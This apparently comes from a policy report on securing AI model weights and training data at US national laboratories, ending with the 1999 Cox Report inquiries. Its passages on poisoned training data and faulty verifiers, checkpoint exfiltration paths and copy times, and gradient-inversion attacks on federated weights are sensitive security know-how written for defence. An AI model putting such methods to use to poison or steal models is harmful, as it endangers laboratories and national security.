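Theft of GS1's weights is a concern only until Arcee publishes them. A thief who got them earlier would gain a head start, and perhaps a checkpoint from before Arcee added any safeguards. More seriously, a theft would take away Arcee's option not to publish. If testers found that the model could help with a cyberattack, for example, Arcee could change or withhold the official version but not the stolen copy. The executive order's security rules for outside collaborators would presumably apply to Arcee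 before publication.

Some of the files related to the model need protection for longer. Contributors can restrict how others use their data, and the programme's private tests lose their value if developers can train on them.

Poisoned contributions are a greater danger for GS1 than theft. An attacker could contribute doctored training data or a faulty verifier. If the verifier rewarded wrong answers, reinforcement learning would train the model to produce them. Arcee intends GS1 to write and repair scientific code, where a small numerical error can go unnoticed for a long time. The laboratories would be among the users most exposed to a poisoned model.

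Good provenance records would help Arcee find the source of such a problem, but the company might still have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again to remove it from the model. A complete record would also be hard to assemble because it would have to cover the training of other AI models, which produced more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, according to The Decoder.

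The plan for GS1 limits what a faulty model could do inside a laboratory. The software around it will run approved tools in an isolated environment and record each action, and people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and computing resources. GS1 will not get blanket access to DOE systems. But someone who downloads the weights can run them without this software. DOE acknowledges that models with open weights still need permissions, audit logs and similar controls, and it leaves those controls to whichever institution runs the model.

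Nobody can recall published weights, so testing for dangerous abilities has to happen before release. This is the main argument against exempting American open-weight models from any federal review of new frontier models. Criminals can download and misuse the weights regardless of the developer's nationality. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that people could misuse open models for cyber or biological attacks, though he broadly supports them, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*.

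The argument for an exemption is that Chinese developers already give away strong models. If a review delayed American models, laboratories and companies that wanted open weights would have to use foreign ones or do without. Nvidia signed an open letter in July that urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, Mint reports. Neither the letter nor Amodei's warning is specifically about an exemption from review. Both companies also have money at stake, since Nvidia invests in open-weight developers and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

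Exempting models at the level of Trinity Large would probably do little harm, because comparable weights are already public. An exemption becomes harder to defend as open models approach the frontier, so a rule based on a model's abilities would make more sense than one based on whether its weights are open. DOE could also test GS1 for dangerous abilities itself, since its scientists are already designing evaluations for the model. The evaluations described so far test whether GS1's scientific work is sound and reproducible.

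## Outside projects on the open supercomputers and who holds their checkpoints

Outside scientists train AI models on the same supercomputers as the laboratories' staff, mainly Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. At least one university team has used more computing to train a language model on Frontier than Argonne used for either AuroraGPT model in the table above. While such a project runs, the laboratory stores its checkpoints. The outside team decides who may read them, and any member who can read a checkpoint can also copy it off the laboratory's systems.

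### How outsiders get computer time

Three programmes divide up the time on Frontier and Aurora. In its overview of the rules, INCITE (2024) gives their shares as 60, 30 and 10 per cent:

- INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) takes proposals once a year, in any field of science. It expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per project on each machine. A node-hour is the use of one node for one hour.
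- The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, or ALCC, also runs yearly. It favours work related to DOE's mission or to a national emergency, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*. Its share can be as low as 10 per cent, as insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) notes.
- The directors of the two computing centres award the remaining time at their discretion. Scientists can ask for it at any time, often to test their code before an INCITE application, according to OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). (OLCF is the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier.)

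A typical discretionary award on Frontier is only 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, so a team that wants to train a large model needs one of the other two programmes. Argonne also has some smaller allocation programmes. One of them, APEX, gives AI teams computer time and help from laboratory staff, according to ALCF's *Allocation Programs and Awards*.

INCITE accepts applicants from universities, companies and government laboratories anywhere in the world. Citizenship does not affect eligibility, and a foreign team does not need an American collaborator. A quarter to a third of new proposals succeed. Reviewers judge the scientific merit, the methods, the team and how well the code will run on the machine. The published criteria do not include whether someone could misuse the result.

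Security screening comes after the award. Oak Ridge's export-control office reviews each project to see whether it will use or generate sensitive or proprietary data, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*. The principal investigator, who leads the project, must approve every user account. Foreign participants also submit their details to the laboratory's personnel system, and approval takes 15 to 35 days.

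OLCF refuses applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and nobody may use its computers on behalf of people from those countries. China and Russia are not on the list, so their citizens go through the same individual approval as other foreigners.

### What the user agreements cover

Each participant's employer must sign a user agreement with the company that runs the laboratory, which at Oak Ridge is UT-Battelle. According to OLCF's summary of the standard agreement, users promise their best efforts to publish their results in a journal or conference proceedings, and they must disclose any invention. Their institution may take title to the invention, but the government keeps some rights. Users must also obey export-control law, which may require the government's permission to transfer controlled information.

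These terms do not clearly cover a trained model, because a file of weights is not a publication and not obviously an invention. The summary does not rule out publishing a paper about a model and keeping the weights private, or releasing them with the paper, so the team and its employer presumably decide.

A company that wants to keep its results secret can sign a proprietary agreement and pay the full cost of the computer time. INCITE peer-reviews these proposals like any others. A project is not proprietary just because it uses proprietary software or data, so a company could bring its own private model to Frontier under the standard agreement and train it further, as long as it tried to publish the results.

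OLCF bans some material outright, including classified information and anything on the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Principal investigators are "strictly responsible" for knowing whether their projects generate any of it. Someone simulating a jet engine can know this fairly easily, but the leader of a language-model project would have to test the finished model to find out what it can produce. The export-control office reviews the project before training starts, and so before there is a finished model to test.

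### A language model trained on Frontier

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that the team trained using an INCITE award, mostly in December 2024. Unusually, Huginn can repeat its middle layers many times before it produces each token, which lets it spend more computation on a hard problem without writing out its reasoning.

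The Huginn paper does not name the award. It was probably ALCF's award for *Democratizing AI by Training Deployable Open-source Language Models*, since Abhinav Bhatele and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland led that project and also co-wrote the Huginn paper. Their project included a scientist from Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, and the Huginn team had some funding from an AI centre in Tübingen, Germany. People at all three institutions could have had a legitimate reason to open the same checkpoints.

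Huginn answered 31 per cent of the questions on MMLU correctly, only a little better than guessing. Its best score on school-level mathematics problems was 42 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for OLMo 2, a larger open model trained on five times as much text.

The run used 4,096 graphics processors on 512 of Frontier's 9,408 nodes. Geiping and colleagues estimate that, because of the repeated layers, it took about as much computation as training a conventional model with 32 billion parameters. The formula in the previous section gives 6 × 32 billion parameters × 0.8 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, nearly twice as many as for AuroraGPT-7B.

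The team had to train in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, whenever Frontier had room, and save its progress in each segment to continue in the next. By the end it had about 350 checkpoints, roughly one for every half hour of training.

Those segments add up to at most 129,000 node-hours, about a quarter of the smallest award INCITE now expects to make. The Huginn team got about 58 trillion operations per second from each processor. At that speed, 2 million node-hours would provide about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times as many as Arcee used for Trinity Large. A bigger model would probably run less efficiently, because Huginn was small enough for every processor to hold a complete copy, but an outside team with a large award could still train a model worth stealing.

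### The life of a checkpoint

The Huginn team published its final model and eight intermediate checkpoints. It offered the others on request while it looked for somewhere to host all 350, according to tomg-group-umd's *Huginn-0125*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face. So the team held more than 300 unreleased checkpoints for a time. The table shows what would happen to one of them under the current rules in OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers*. Orion is the file system that Frontier's projects share, and Kronos is the archive.

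| Location | Who can read it by default | When OLCF may delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Orion, member folder | The user who saved it | After 90 days without use |
| Orion, project folder | All members of the project | After 90 days without use |
| Orion, world folder | Any user of the system | After 90 days without use |
| Kronos | The same three choices | 90 days after the project ends |
| Another institution or a laptop | Anyone the new holder allows | Never |

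OLCF staff and approved vendor employees with administrator privileges can read files in any folder on Orion and Kronos and log in as other users. They generally do not give anyone else access unless the owner requests a change of ownership or they suspect misuse, crime or a security violation.

A user who saves a checkpoint is responsible for setting its permissions, and for the leak if they put it in the world folder by mistake. OLCF does not guarantee that other people will not read, change or delete a user's data. The principal investigator is responsible for the project's membership and for any sensitive information the project produces.

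Members can normally write to the project folder, so any of them could replace a checkpoint with an altered copy. OLCF checks files for accidental corruption, but those checks would not catch deliberate changes by an authorised user. A team can detect such changes by computing a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and storing the hashes elsewhere.

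OLCF does not back up Orion, and it deletes files that nobody has read or changed for 90 days. The purge is meant to free disk space, but it also removes forgotten checkpoints that might otherwise remain readable for years. A team that wants to keep a checkpoint has to move it, for example to Kronos, which has room for 200 terabytes per project. OLCF's documentation gives two different permission settings for the shared project folder on Kronos, one that admits only project members and one that would also let other users open it. A team with a valuable model should check which setting its folder has.

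When a project ends, its members have 30 days to retrieve their data, and OLCF deletes whatever remains after 90 days. OLCF also reserves the right to give a former user's data to others who work on the same or a similar project.

Members copy checkpoints out through data transfer nodes, computers that OLCF has tuned to send large files over long distances. After logging in with a PIN and a code from a security token, a member can send the file to another institution or to his own laptop with ordinary Unix commands or a transfer service called Globus. The instructions for an ordinary project do not include an approval step.

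Globus does not preserve file permissions. A file that only its owner could read on Orion becomes readable by every user of the receiving computer, unless the permissions on its folder block them. OLCF has no control over the new copy.

### How long a copy takes

Copying a file takes t = 8S/R seconds, where S is the file's size in bytes and R is the connection speed in bits per second. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, and Huginn takes up 7 gigabytes.

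| Connection speed | Huginn (7 GB) | 400-billion-parameter model (800 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 0.14 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 6 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 16 hours | 74 days |

Real transfers take longer, because other traffic shares the connection and the receiving disks may not keep up. But DOE built its science network, ESnet, to move large datasets quickly between the laboratories and their collaborators, and the computing centres have designed their storage for fast transfers too. Kronos can exchange up to 200 gigabytes a second with the data transfer nodes, so the 800-gigabyte file could reach those nodes in four seconds.

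One way to protect weights is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. This suits a company that sells only a model's answers. One megabit per second is enough to send text to well over a thousand readers at once, but a thief would need 74 days to copy the large model at that speed and might be caught long before then. The limit is much less useful for a small model like Huginn, which a thief could copy overnight.

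OLCF could not put such a limit on all of Frontier. An Orion project folder can hold 50 terabytes, and transferring that much data out would take nearly 13 years at one megabit per second, compared with 11 hours at 10 gigabits per second. OLCF would instead have to keep valuable weights on a separate system and limit only that system's outbound traffic.

### The American Science Cloud

The Genesis Mission is adding another way for outsiders to reach the laboratories' models. DOE is building the American Science Cloud to host and distribute AI models and scientific data to the wider research community, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). American Science Cloud's *AmSC January Webinar Part2 Slides* describe plans for a single programming interface for data, models and computing across the laboratories.

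The first funding round gives 342 organisations access, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. The Department of Energy also counts 342 institutions taking part in the 278 projects it chose in July. They are 16 national laboratories, 142 universities, 157 companies, 13 nonprofits and 14 other bodies, according to Scientific Computing World's *US energy department unveils first wave of Genesis Mission AI research projects*.

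Their staff do not get access automatically. American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* restricts access to first-phase project teams with approval to use the Model Access Gateway, the part of the cloud through which users reach AI models. Teams must apply for this approval, so the number of organisations using the cloud may be well below 342.

If the gateway only passes questions to a model and returns the answers, users never handle the weights, which is safer than giving a whole project a folder of checkpoints. But DOE also wants the cloud to distribute models, and neither the access rules nor the executive order distinguishes querying a model from downloading it. The rules also do not explain how DOE carries out the strict vetting that the order requires. Nearly half of the 342 organisations are companies, and some compete with one another. DOE should decide who may download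 what before anyone stores an unreleased model in the cloud.

### The case for openness, and the controls that already exist

Most outside projects should stay open. Few universities could afford to rent this much computing, and the public gets more from the award if other scientists can build on the result. The University of Maryland's *UMD Team Wins DOE Award to Advance AI Using Supercomputers* says the Maryland project planned from the start to publish its work so that a wide range of users could comment on it. INCITE had backed similar work before. The post *INCITE 2023 Award* says a joint team from the research groups EleutherAI, Mila and LAION won 5.94 million processor-hours on Summit, an earlier Oak Ridge supercomputer, to train foundation models.

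The Huginn team released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so there was little reason to steal them. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the whole run, and researchers can use the checkpoints to study how the model's abilities developed. The team also described two failed attempts. In one, the model ended up with the same internal state for every token in a passage, and in the other it learned to ignore its own repeated layers. Researchers who try a similar design can avoid both problems.

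The same habits would be risky with a much more capable model. A single student might have set the permissions on its latest checkpoint, and he could copy it to his laptop in about an hour.

INCITE says both computing centres follow the moderate baseline, the middle of three levels in the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, but warns that they "cannot guarantee zero risks" to stored information. OLCF can monitor everything users do, disables accounts after six months without use, and makes all users reapply every year. These measures work best against outsiders with a stolen password or an old account. They are weaker against a project member who takes a checkpoint, because copying files out is a normal part of the work.

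OLCF also has a stricter arrangement for projects with medical records or export-controlled military data. These projects use Frontier's processors but keep their files on a separate file system that only their own members can open. OLCF checks each user's nationality. The project must register the internet addresses of the computers that will handle the data and must encrypt every transfer. If a user loosens the permissions on a home folder, the system resets them.

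OLCF could put a valuable unreleased model there without building much, though it would have to add any limit it wanted on outgoing traffic. But weights do not qualify automatically, so someone has to declare the model sensitive, preferably before the first checkpoint exists. INCITE already requires applicants to identify sensitive data in their proposals, including data their software will produce. It could also ask how large and capable a model they expect to train.

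## AI models at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Since 2025 Los Alamos has had a copy of OpenAI's o3, whose weights are not published, on the Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore have also trained a language model together, starting from weights that Meta gives away. Both efforts now involve classified computers. A thief would want OpenAI's weights from Venado. Because the joint model started from public weights, a thief would want it for whatever it had learned from the laboratories' own documents.

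### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the agreement with OpenAI on 30 January 2025. OpenAI would install one of its o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. The laboratory would move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, Microsoft would help deploy the model, which would be "o1 or another" in the series.

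In May 2025 OpenAI staff brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's own announcements do not describe the delivery, so this account relies on Vox, whose reporter visited in January 2026. Carrying the files by hand makes sense because nobody can intercept them on a network, and even a model with a trillion weights would fit on a drive or two. If OpenAI also encrypted the drives and sent the key separately, they would have been useless to a thief, but Vox does not report whether it did.

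The date Venado joined the classified network is less clear. On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox dates the move to August. Both can be right if Los Alamos moved Venado early that month, or began the work earlier in the summer and finished in August. The move was complete by 28 August, about three months after the weights arrived.

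The location of the weights during those months is uncertain. Vox writes that researchers at first used "the system" for a wide range of science. If "the system" means o3, OpenAI's weights spent the early summer on a machine also used for unclassified projects. If it means Venado, the weights may have stayed in storage until after the move. The second reading fits the laboratory's announcement better.

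Scientists at all three weapons laboratories now use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." The laboratory lists research on ageing plutonium and on safeguards against biological threats among Venado's uses. Mike Lang, who directs its National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could also help to design a high explosive that is safer to drop, or cheaper weapon components. Such design work goes beyond OpenAI's public description. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories* describes a nuclear security programme that aims to reduce the risk of war and secure nuclear materials and weapons.

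According to Vox, the chatbot has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. It probably cannot reach all of that data, because Grider showed the reporter a tape library of nuclear data that the laboratory considers too sensitive for an accessible network. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as training data for AI, but nobody in the article claims that Los Alamos has trained o3 on them.

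Answering questions does not change a model's weights, so scientists can show o3 secret documents without adding them to its weights, although any saved prompts and answers will contain them. If Los Alamos trained o3 further on test records, the new weights file would probably contain both OpenAI's trade secrets and Restricted Data, and OpenAI could not reasonably ask for it back.

### Who controls the copy

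OpenAI promises a "careful and selective review of use cases" and says that researchers with security clearances will advise on safety, so some of its employees can learn how the weapons laboratories want to use the model. Neither the company's statement nor the laboratory's announcements cover who may inspect the weights, who decides when to replace them, or what happens to the copy if the partnership ends.

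Venado has to load the weights of OpenAI's model into memory to answer a question, so the laboratory's system administrators could probably copy them unless OpenAI has added some special protection. OpenAI cannot update the model or switch it off remotely, because Venado is not connected to the internet. A new version would presumably need another delivery.

OpenAI kept more control in an agreement it reached with the Department of Defense in early 2026. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, OpenAI supplies those models only through the cloud, has full discretion over the safety software around them, and can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. The company argued that cloud-only deployment made its limits on use easier to enforce. By that argument, its limits are harder to enforce on a copy inside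 Los Alamos, although the Venado agreement may contain restrictions that neither side has published.

An outsider would find it hard to steal o3's weights from Venado, because hackers cannot reach it over the internet and its users need clearances. But the weights get this protection only because of the network they are on, since weights trained for a commercial product are not Restricted Data. Installing o3 at Los Alamos did not make the weights any safer overall, because OpenAI still needs copies on other computers to serve its customers, and a thief can go after whichever copy is easiest to reach. A classified network would do much more to protect a model that existed nowhere else, such as one the government had trained itself.

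Vox doesn't mention a successor to o3 on Venado or a model there from another company. It reports that Los Alamos planned to open two more AI supercomputers in summer 2026, partly because Venado's move had cut off several unclassified projects. Sandia's staff also use OpenAI's technology, but for sensitive unclassified questions. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, the laboratory set up its own instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The model's weights presumably stay in Microsoft's data centres, so Sandia doesn't have to guard them, but it relies on Azure to protect its questions.

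### Training one model at three laboratories

Sandia leads the joint project, and NNSA funds it through its Advanced Simulation and Computing programme. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, December 2025) announced a prototype called Chandler, after an Arizona city that symbolises a midpoint between the laboratories. Sandia hopes such models will shorten the modernisation of nuclear weapons, which can take more than ten years.

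Commercial models often answer questions about this work badly because the relevant documents are not on the internet. One remedy is to let an existing model search the documents when someone asks a question. But the laboratories cannot easily share their documents with one another, which limits this approach, as Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, points out. They chose federated learning instead, which trains a single model on data in several places. Each round has four steps:

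1. A server sends the same weights to every laboratory.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own data, so the copies begin to differ.
3. Each laboratory sends its new weights back to the server but keeps its data.
4. The server averages the copies into one model, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

The usual rule for the fourth step is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2017. It gives more influence to participants with more data. For three laboratories it is

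w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + (n₃/n)w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights that the laboratories send back, n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of training examples they used, and n is the total. Suppose that one weight starts the round at 0.50 and the laboratories return these values:

| Laboratory | Training examples | Share of total | Returned value | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
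| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.57 |

The new value is 0.57. A plain average would be 0.63, because C's outlying result would count as much as A's. The server repeats this calculation for every weight in the model.

In the project's first tests, each laboratory had an equal share of the data, so the standard rule would have given each a weight of one third. The laboratories' own collections differ in size. Carlson puts Sandia's initial set at about 150 million tokens and gives no figures for the others. Under the standard rule, a laboratory with a much larger collection would largely determine what the joint model learned.

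### NVFlare and the agreement to exchange weights

The laboratories use NVFlare, a free program from Nvidia, to manage the exchange. At each site, an NVFlare client runs on a login node, the computer people use to access a supercomputer. The client receives the model, submits a training job to the supercomputer's queue and returns the new weights through an encrypted tunnel. Because the client opens the tunnel, the server does not have to log in to each laboratory.

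The team also tried swarm learning, in which the laboratories exchange weights directly and a randomly chosen laboratory averages them. This used too much memory on the login nodes, so the team switched to a central server for its larger models. The central server is easier to run, but it is an attractive target because it receives every laboratory's weights.

A copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 gigabytes, according to Carlson. His slides attribute this to four bytes per weight, but the figure matches two bytes per weight. In a run of eight rounds, the server would send out 24 copies and receive 24 back, or about 6 terabytes before any compression. The checkpoints from long runs also need protection.

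Before the laboratories could send one another weights, the directors of their Advanced Simulation and Computing programmes had to sign a memorandum of understanding on data management and weight transfers. Sandia Lab News credits the memorandum with making the exchange possible but does not give its terms. The most useful missing detail is whether and how anyone inspects the weights before they leave a laboratory.

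The method saves time because the laboratories train in parallel. Carlson reports the following times for two passes through a collection of about 2 billion tokens:

| Model size | All data at one site | Sandia's third only | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion parameters | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 38 hours | 12 hours | Still in progress |

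The 70-billion-parameter runs used far more processors, so their times are not comparable with the other rows. Federated training took about 1.6 times as long as training on Sandia's third alone for the 1-billion-parameter model, and about 1.9 times as long for the 8-billion-parameter model. The federated times can include time in the queue, which may explain part of the difference.

The comparison was meant to show whether the federated model is as good as one trained on all the data in one place, but these figures do not show that. The science laboratories provide better evidence on quality. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a federated run that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry tasks using four Office of Science supercomputers. Each site had different kinds of task, and the joint model had a lower error than any site's own model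 throughout.

### Did the laboratories use classified data?

The published tests used public data, so they could show that the software worked without putting any weapons data at risk. The team took papers posted on the preprint site arXiv since January 2024, after the cut-off for the training data of Meta's Llama 3 models, and divided them among the laboratories. It then trained the models further on these papers.

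Carlson also lists a second collection, which he describes as actual data from the three laboratories. It is unclear whether any of it went into Chandler. When Sandia announced the prototype, Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation office, still described classified training as something NNSA was "going to need".

By September 2026 the laboratories had installed the system on classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, and used it to train models on what Kotevska and colleagues call "proprietary data spread across the three NNSA labs". Proprietary data is not necessarily classified, but the paper also mentions a "classified portion" of the work that nobody outside NNSA's facilities can reproduce. Most likely, the prototype tests were unclassified and the laboratories have since trained models on at least some classified data.

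The team has also added Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano to its base models. Nvidia publishes the model's weights, as Meta does for Llama, so the laboratories have no company secret to protect in this project.

### What the weights can reveal

In May 2026 Sandia presented "federated large language models that keep NNSA data secure" at a technology exhibition, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026). That description is too strong, because federated learning keeps each laboratory's documents in place but shares model weights that depend on them.

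An attacker who has a laboratory's weights from before and after a round of training can subtract one set from the other to see what changed. If the laboratory had taken a single training step on a single document, the attacker could invent a text, calculate the change it would cause, and keep adjusting the text until that change matched the real one. Researchers have used this method, called a gradient-inversion attack, to recover training data. A membership-inference attack only tests whether a particular document was in the training set, for example by checking whether the model predicts its wording unusually well.

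Reconstruction would be much harder in the laboratories' runs. In the arXiv test, each laboratory had about 41,000 examples and went through them twice over eight rounds, so each set of weights it sent back combined the effects of roughly 10,000 examples. Averaging then mixes the three laboratories' contributions but does not hide them completely from the participants. In the example above, laboratory C knows its own value and the final average, so it can work out that A and B together contributed 0.48. If there were only two laboratories, each could calculate the other's weights exactly.

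Memorisation is probably the greater danger, because anyone who can question the finished model might exploit it, even without access to the exchange. The Sandia team wants a model that "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it." That would be a good standard for copyright or medical privacy, but it does not protect nuclear secrets, because the definition of Restricted Data covers information however it is worded. If a model can explain a classified design in new words, its answer is as secret as the original document.

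Some leakage among the three laboratories is acceptable because the project is meant to let their cleared staff learn from one another's work. However, pooling three collections makes the need-to-know rule even harder to apply. The consequences would be much worse if someone carried the weights out of the laboratories, and the 130-gigabyte file fits easily on a portable drive.

Each technical defence covers only part of the problem. According to *NVIDIA FLARE* (2022), NVFlare supports homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without reading them. This would protect each laboratory's weights from the server, but the laboratories would still have to decrypt the averaged model to use it, which would also decrypt anything the model had memorised.

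Differential privacy deals with memorisation more directly by adding random noise during training. A training method M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

with small values of ε and δ. In other words, adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result, so the model cannot reveal much about that record. But a weapons secret may appear in hundreds of reports, and hiding each report separately does not hide a fact that they all contain. A stricter version treats a laboratory's whole collection as one record. With only three participants, the noise needed to hide one of them would probably drown out most of what it had to teach.

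Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy can make a model significantly less useful, and that researchers have tested its improved versions only in controlled settings. They also describe a watermarking method that would help only after a model's weights had leaked, when investigators could use it to trace the leak to the participant responsible.

In the joint project, the laboratories rely on release reviews and other controls to manage the remaining risk from sharing weights. Kotevska and colleagues list measuring such leakage in large deployed systems as an unsolved problem, so reviewers have no validated test to apply. Until one exists, the laboratories should protect the joint weights as strictly as the most sensitive document in the training data.

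## The Cox Report and the 1999 security inquiries

In 1999 a House committee, the intelligence agencies and a presidential panel examined whether China had stolen nuclear secrets from the weapons laboratories. They agreed that Chinese spies had obtained some classified information about American warheads. They differed over how much this information had helped China, and none showed publicly that the most important data had come from a laboratory. The scandal still led Congress to create the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

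### The walk-in document

Between 1992 and 1996 China conducted a series of nuclear tests, apparently to develop smaller and lighter warheads, and American analysts began to debate whether China was using stolen designs. In 1995 a walk-in, or unsolicited volunteer, approached the CIA outside China and handed over a Chinese government document marked "Secret". The document contained design information on the W-88, the most advanced American warhead, and technical information on five others, according to *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), the second chapter of the House committee's report.

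The United States deploys the W-88 warhead on the missiles of its Trident submarines. In *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, the physicist Richard Garwin describes it as a thermonuclear weapon inside a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches wide at the base. It explodes with about 30 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. Its analysts still judged the American design information in the document to be genuine, but whoever sent it could have chosen what to include. *China*, a Congressional Research Service overview updated in 2006, lists several possible motives. China may have wanted to deter the United States from intervening in a regional crisis, to start a disruptive spy hunt, or to make Americans suspicious of Chinese students so that they would go home. A rival of China may have planted the document, or the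 walk-in may have wanted money.

DOE investigators looked for people who had worked on the W-88's design and had also travelled to China or met Chinese scientists. By the spring of 1995 they had a suspect at Los Alamos, Wen Ho Lee. The government never charged him with espionage. The investigators assumed that the leak came from someone who had helped to design the warhead, so they could not have found a source in the Navy or at a missile contractor. As of January 1999, neither DOE nor the FBI had begun to investigate how China learned about the other five warheads.

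### What the Cox committee claimed

The House committee, under Representative Christopher Cox, began work in June 1998 on a different subject, the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets. It took up the nuclear laboratories only in October, according to Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report on 30 December. The public version, usually called the Cox Report, came out on 25 May 1999. It made four main claims about nuclear weapons:

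- China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and on the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation.
- The stolen information put China's knowledge of thermonuclear weapon design "on a par with our own."
- The thefts had saved China years of work and helped it to test the smaller warheads that its new mobile missiles would need.
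- Chinese intelligence had penetrated the weapons laboratories for decades and almost certainly still did.

The public evidence for these claims was thin, consisting mainly of the walk-in document, the Chinese tests and a few older cases. The committee said the Clinton administration had forbidden it to publish more. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles* that the classified version drew heavily on Chinese-language material, so the committee may have had better evidence than it could publish.

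The best-documented case was that of Peter Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos from 1984 to 1991. On a trip to China in 1985, he explained to weapons scientists how lasers can compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until it produces a tiny fusion explosion, which helps researchers study the physics of full-sized bombs. The FBI investigated him for years but found no incriminating evidence until he confessed in interviews in 1997. He pleaded guilty and received a year in a halfway house, a $20,000 fine and 3,000 hours of community service. DOE had declassified the laser information in 1993, which CRS gives as one reason prosecutors did not charge him with espionage.

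The committee also described an American scientist whose Chinese hosts pressed him to solve a weapons problem during an official exchange. He knew the answer was classified, so he offered an analogy instead, and saw at once that they had understood. Because no file or document changed hands, controls on the laboratory's computers could not have stopped him.

Cox's committee qualified some of its claims. It said that China "may have acquired" blueprints and would find it hard to build an exact copy of the W-88. Some politicians were less careful. On 10 June, Bartlett (1999), in *Cox Report Puts Bombshells on Public Record*, told the House that China had stolen the W-88's design and that its penetration of American nuclear secrets was "almost total."

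### The damage assessment and the Jeremiah review

Cox's committee had asked the government to assess the damage, and in February 1999 CIA director George Tenet gave the job to Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear programmes. According to CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), Walpole's team included several agencies and weapon designers from all three weapons laboratories. He told them to distinguish between what they knew, did not know, could not know, judged from evidence and speculated.

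Tenet released the main findings on 21 April, a month before the public version of the Cox Report. According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, the agencies concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its weapons programme by steering its designers away from unpromising approaches. China had at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, including the W-88.

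The agencies could not determine how much information China had obtained or whether it included any blueprints. They thought China was more likely to use the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. China had also learned from publications, conferences, declassified American documents, press leaks and its own research, and the agencies could not tell how much each source had contributed. They had so far seen no apparent modernisation of China's deployed missiles.

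The laboratories had an interest in the assessment's result, because a finding of small losses would make them look better. But the work would have been difficult without them, since few others could judge how useful a piece of design information would be. An outside panel led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment before its release and agreed with it.

Jeremiah's panel added in CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) that other countries had obtained American secrets for decades, but that American research had generally kept the United States ahead of them. It said cuts in research had reduced that lead, so each loss now mattered more. The panel also warned that the intelligence agencies had too few analysts with technical and language skills, and that the government had pulled people off other work to assess these losses. Such a shortage makes it harder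 to notice a theft as well as to measure its effects.

### The Stanford critique and Garwin's argument

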